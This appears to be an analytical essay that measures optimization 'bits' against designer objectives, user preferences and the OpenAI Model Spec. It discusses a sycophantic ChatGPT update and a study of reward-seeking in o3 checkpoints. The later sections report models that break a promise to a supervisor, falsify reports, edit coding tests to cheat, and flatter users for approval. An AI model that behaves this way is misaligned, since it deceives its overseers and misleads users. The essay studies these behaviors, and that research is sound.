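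On ordinary questions, the answers that people like are mostly good ones, so we assume a correlation of 0.6 between the two signals. When the user is in the wrong, in a quarrel for instance, people tend to like answers that the designer ranks low, so we assume a correlation of −0.6. The table shows the bits at the returned answer's average level. As in the best-of-n calculations, an average answer scores 1 bit.

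| Weight on designer's signal and on thumbs | Ordinary question, designer's objective | Ordinary question, momentary preferences | User in the wrong, designer's objective | User in the wrong, momentary preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 6.92 | 5.55 | 6.08 | 0.68 |
| Equal | 6.33 | 6.33 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 1 to 2 | 5.55 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 6.08 |

The answer reaches 7.36 bits by the program's own score in every row, for both kinds of question. On ordinary questions, giving more weight to thumbs ratings does little harm, because the answer still ranks in about the top 2% by the designer's objective. When the user is in the wrong, the same shift takes the answer from excellent to slightly worse than average by that objective. A test set made up mainly of ordinary questions could easily fail to reveal this drop, and test users would report that they liked the new version better.

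When a program over-optimizes a reward model, it searches too far against a fixed score. Here the amount of search is the same in every row, and only the score changes. The thumbs signal still has some value. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but added that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses. The high ratings for potentially harmful conversations with Claude fit that tendency.

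Most ChatGPT users see one answer at a time, so they have no shortlist to choose from and no selection bits. But OpenAI made their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings part of the score that trains the next version, so one person's momentary preferences help determine which answers other people see. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and this influence may matter more than anything a single user selects. The user's search bits and selection bits, as defined here, don't include it.

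### What the Model Spec ranks

A published objective is rarely written as a ranking. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models comply with the objectives their developers publish, OpenAI's document includes examples of compliant and non-compliant responses. Each example ranks one pair of responses. The rest of the document consists of rules and defaults, and in the 2025 version OpenAI acknowledged that the defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

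A rule by itself supports very few bits. Suppose a rule against flattery excludes a quarter of 1,024 drafts and treats the other 768 as equally good. Any permitted draft then scores log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits. A blind pick averages 0.31 bits, so the most careful chooser gains only 0.1 bits over it. If the rule leaves the 768 drafts unranked instead of tied, the method for incomplete orderings allows a permitted draft any score from 0.42 to 10 bits. Rules like this one are good for identifying failures, but they don't rank the acceptable messages.

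In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values (announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect people's agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes each one. Honesty, for example, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

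These values don't settle whether draft A, with its made-up work trip, is better than the honest draft B. Honesty, as summarized, concerns the model's own truthfulness, and the woman knows there is no trip. Care for the friend might favor the excuse, since many people consider such excuses good manners. Harm minimization covers foreseeable consequences, including the friend finding out. Two people could read the Spec correctly and still rank the drafts differently.

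In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old one. He remarks that the five values frequently conflict, and complains that in many of the new examples several considerations already support the same answer, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. In terms of an ordering, the examples mostly rank pairs that nobody would dispute.

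Parts of the Spec also depend on the user's preferences. In a statement quoted by Newsroom America, OpenAI describes the Spec's foundation as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that users can explicitly override some of the principles, and that the October revision dropped most of the detailed rules on style so that style could depend more on what each user prefers. To rank two answers by this part of the Spec, we first have to decide which of the user's own preference orderings to use.

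OpenAI takes a middle position on that question. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", so momentary preferences can't be the only standard. It also criticizes a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual view as a decision she has already made.

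This could end in four ways. The model might write the angry email without comment, or quietly write a milder one. Or it might warn the user, who then either sends the angry email anyway or drops the idea. If she would regret the angry email, her considered interests may well put the quietly softened version near the top. The Spec puts that version below both outcomes with a warning, and it doesn't rank those two against each other because that decision is hers. So the designer's objective differs from the user's considered interests in also ranking how she arrives at the email, which an ordering of drafts alone would miss.

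Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz says emphasizes character and virtue, while the Spec emphasizes principles and rules of action. A description of good character probably applies to more situations than a rule, since we can always ask what someone with that character would write. But two people can easily give different answers, so bit counts based on such a description are harder for others to check.

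### What the trained model follows

A model can also follow an ordering other than the designer's objective or the training objective. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

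They used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each test, they had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, about a fictional situation in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what the parties preferred, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

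If a model learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it might use them because it inferred that users like them too. When the documents state that users want single ones, that explanation no longer works, so the difference between the two copies shows whose preference the checkpoint follows.

The first tests used three coding-style choices in which neither option is better. The grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, with an invented EU law. Over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

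Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. If we assume that the model is equally likely by default to keep or break its promise, doing what a party prefers scores 1 bit on that party's ordering, and a coin flip averages half a bit.

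| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gain by the grader's ordering | Gain by the leadership's ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 0.39 | −0.39 |

The gains are averages over the two copies. A model that always kept its promise, or always broke it, would gain nothing by either ordering, because it would follow each party half the time. The early checkpoint's gains are close to zero, and the late one's gain by the grader's ordering is much closer to the maximum of 0.5.

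A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by editing the tests. On one of the style features, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

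The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. Training on invented documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty so much. Such side effects make the absolute figures less reliable, but they explain the growing difference between the copies less well, since both checkpoints learned from the same documents.

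So we shouldn't assume that the training objective is the AI's own ordering. The early checkpoint had already been through some of this training and still followed the grader only slightly. The late checkpoint did follow the grader, but as it had learned about it from false documents. The two late copies broke their promises 87% and 9% of the time with no change to the grader. Unlike a best-of-n program, a trained model has no score to look up when it answers, so we have to measure what it pursues separately.

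None of this shows that GPT-4o flattered people to get a thumbs-up. Training may simply have made agreeable answers more likely. Højmark and colleagues reserve "reward-seeking" for models whose behavior depends on what they believe a grader rewards. A reply in a forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that the paper's method could also be used to study sycophancy, which might help distinguish the two explanations.

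### Whose success the bits measure

The best argument for counting by the designer's objective is that it revealed the April failure when the other available measures didn't. The test users liked the model, which had been trained partly on what users like. OpenAI describes the testers who sensed a problem as experienced designers who had internalized the Model Spec. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the user tests look good.

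Publishing the objective in advance also avoids the circularity of inferring an ordering from the result. The Spec already discouraged flattery, so OpenAI couldn't redefine it as a success afterwards, and outsiders could compare the model's behavior with the Spec themselves. *SpecEval* cites the update as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for having the document, which is that people should be able to understand and help shape AI. Publication doesn't guarantee compliance. According to KIberblick, OpenAI itself writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

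A designer's objective can also include people the chooser ignores. The woman's momentary preferences might give no weight to her friend's feelings, and even her considered interests might give them too little. A designer's rule about the people affected would count those feelings.

The objection to counting by the designer's objective is that the designer's goals may have nothing to do with the chooser's. Suppose a store's shopping assistant, whose builders openly say it should sell the store's own brand, shows a customer two kettles. She reads the descriptions carefully and buys the other brand's kettle, which is cheaper and better. By the designer's objective she has contributed −0.5 selection bits, and she would have contributed 0.5 if she had fallen for the store's advertising. The count is correct, but it measures how useful she was to the store.

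This objection has less force against OpenAI's Spec, because much of the Spec has the model defer to the user. But in those cases we are in effect counting by the user's ordering, and the objection still applies to the other cases. A user who rejects the model's advice for good reasons of her own hasn't chosen badly just because OpenAI would have preferred another answer.

The designer can also change the ordering. OpenAI released the Spec in May 2024, revised it in February and April 2025, and in the 2026 version removed passages about loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated these as matters of style. An answer that ranked high partly for its warmth might rank lower under the new text, even though the answer and its effect on the user are the same. Anyone who counts bits by a published objective should therefore state which version they used.

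The published text may not describe what the designers want. When OpenAI launched the update, it gave more weight to the test users' reactions than to its testers' doubts, and a week later it wrote that this had been "the wrong call". A company, like its users, can show one ordering in its choices and endorse another on reflection. If we treat the launch as a choice between the old version and the new one, it gained half a bit by the test users' ratings and lost half a bit by the Spec.

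The designer's objective is still the right standard for deciding whether a system works as its builders promised, and therefore for judging much of what the AI contributes. It is a poor standard for the person's contribution, unless she has adopted the builders' goals. If the model warns a user about an angry email and she sends it anyway, we can judge the warning by the Spec, but we have to judge her decision by her considered interests.
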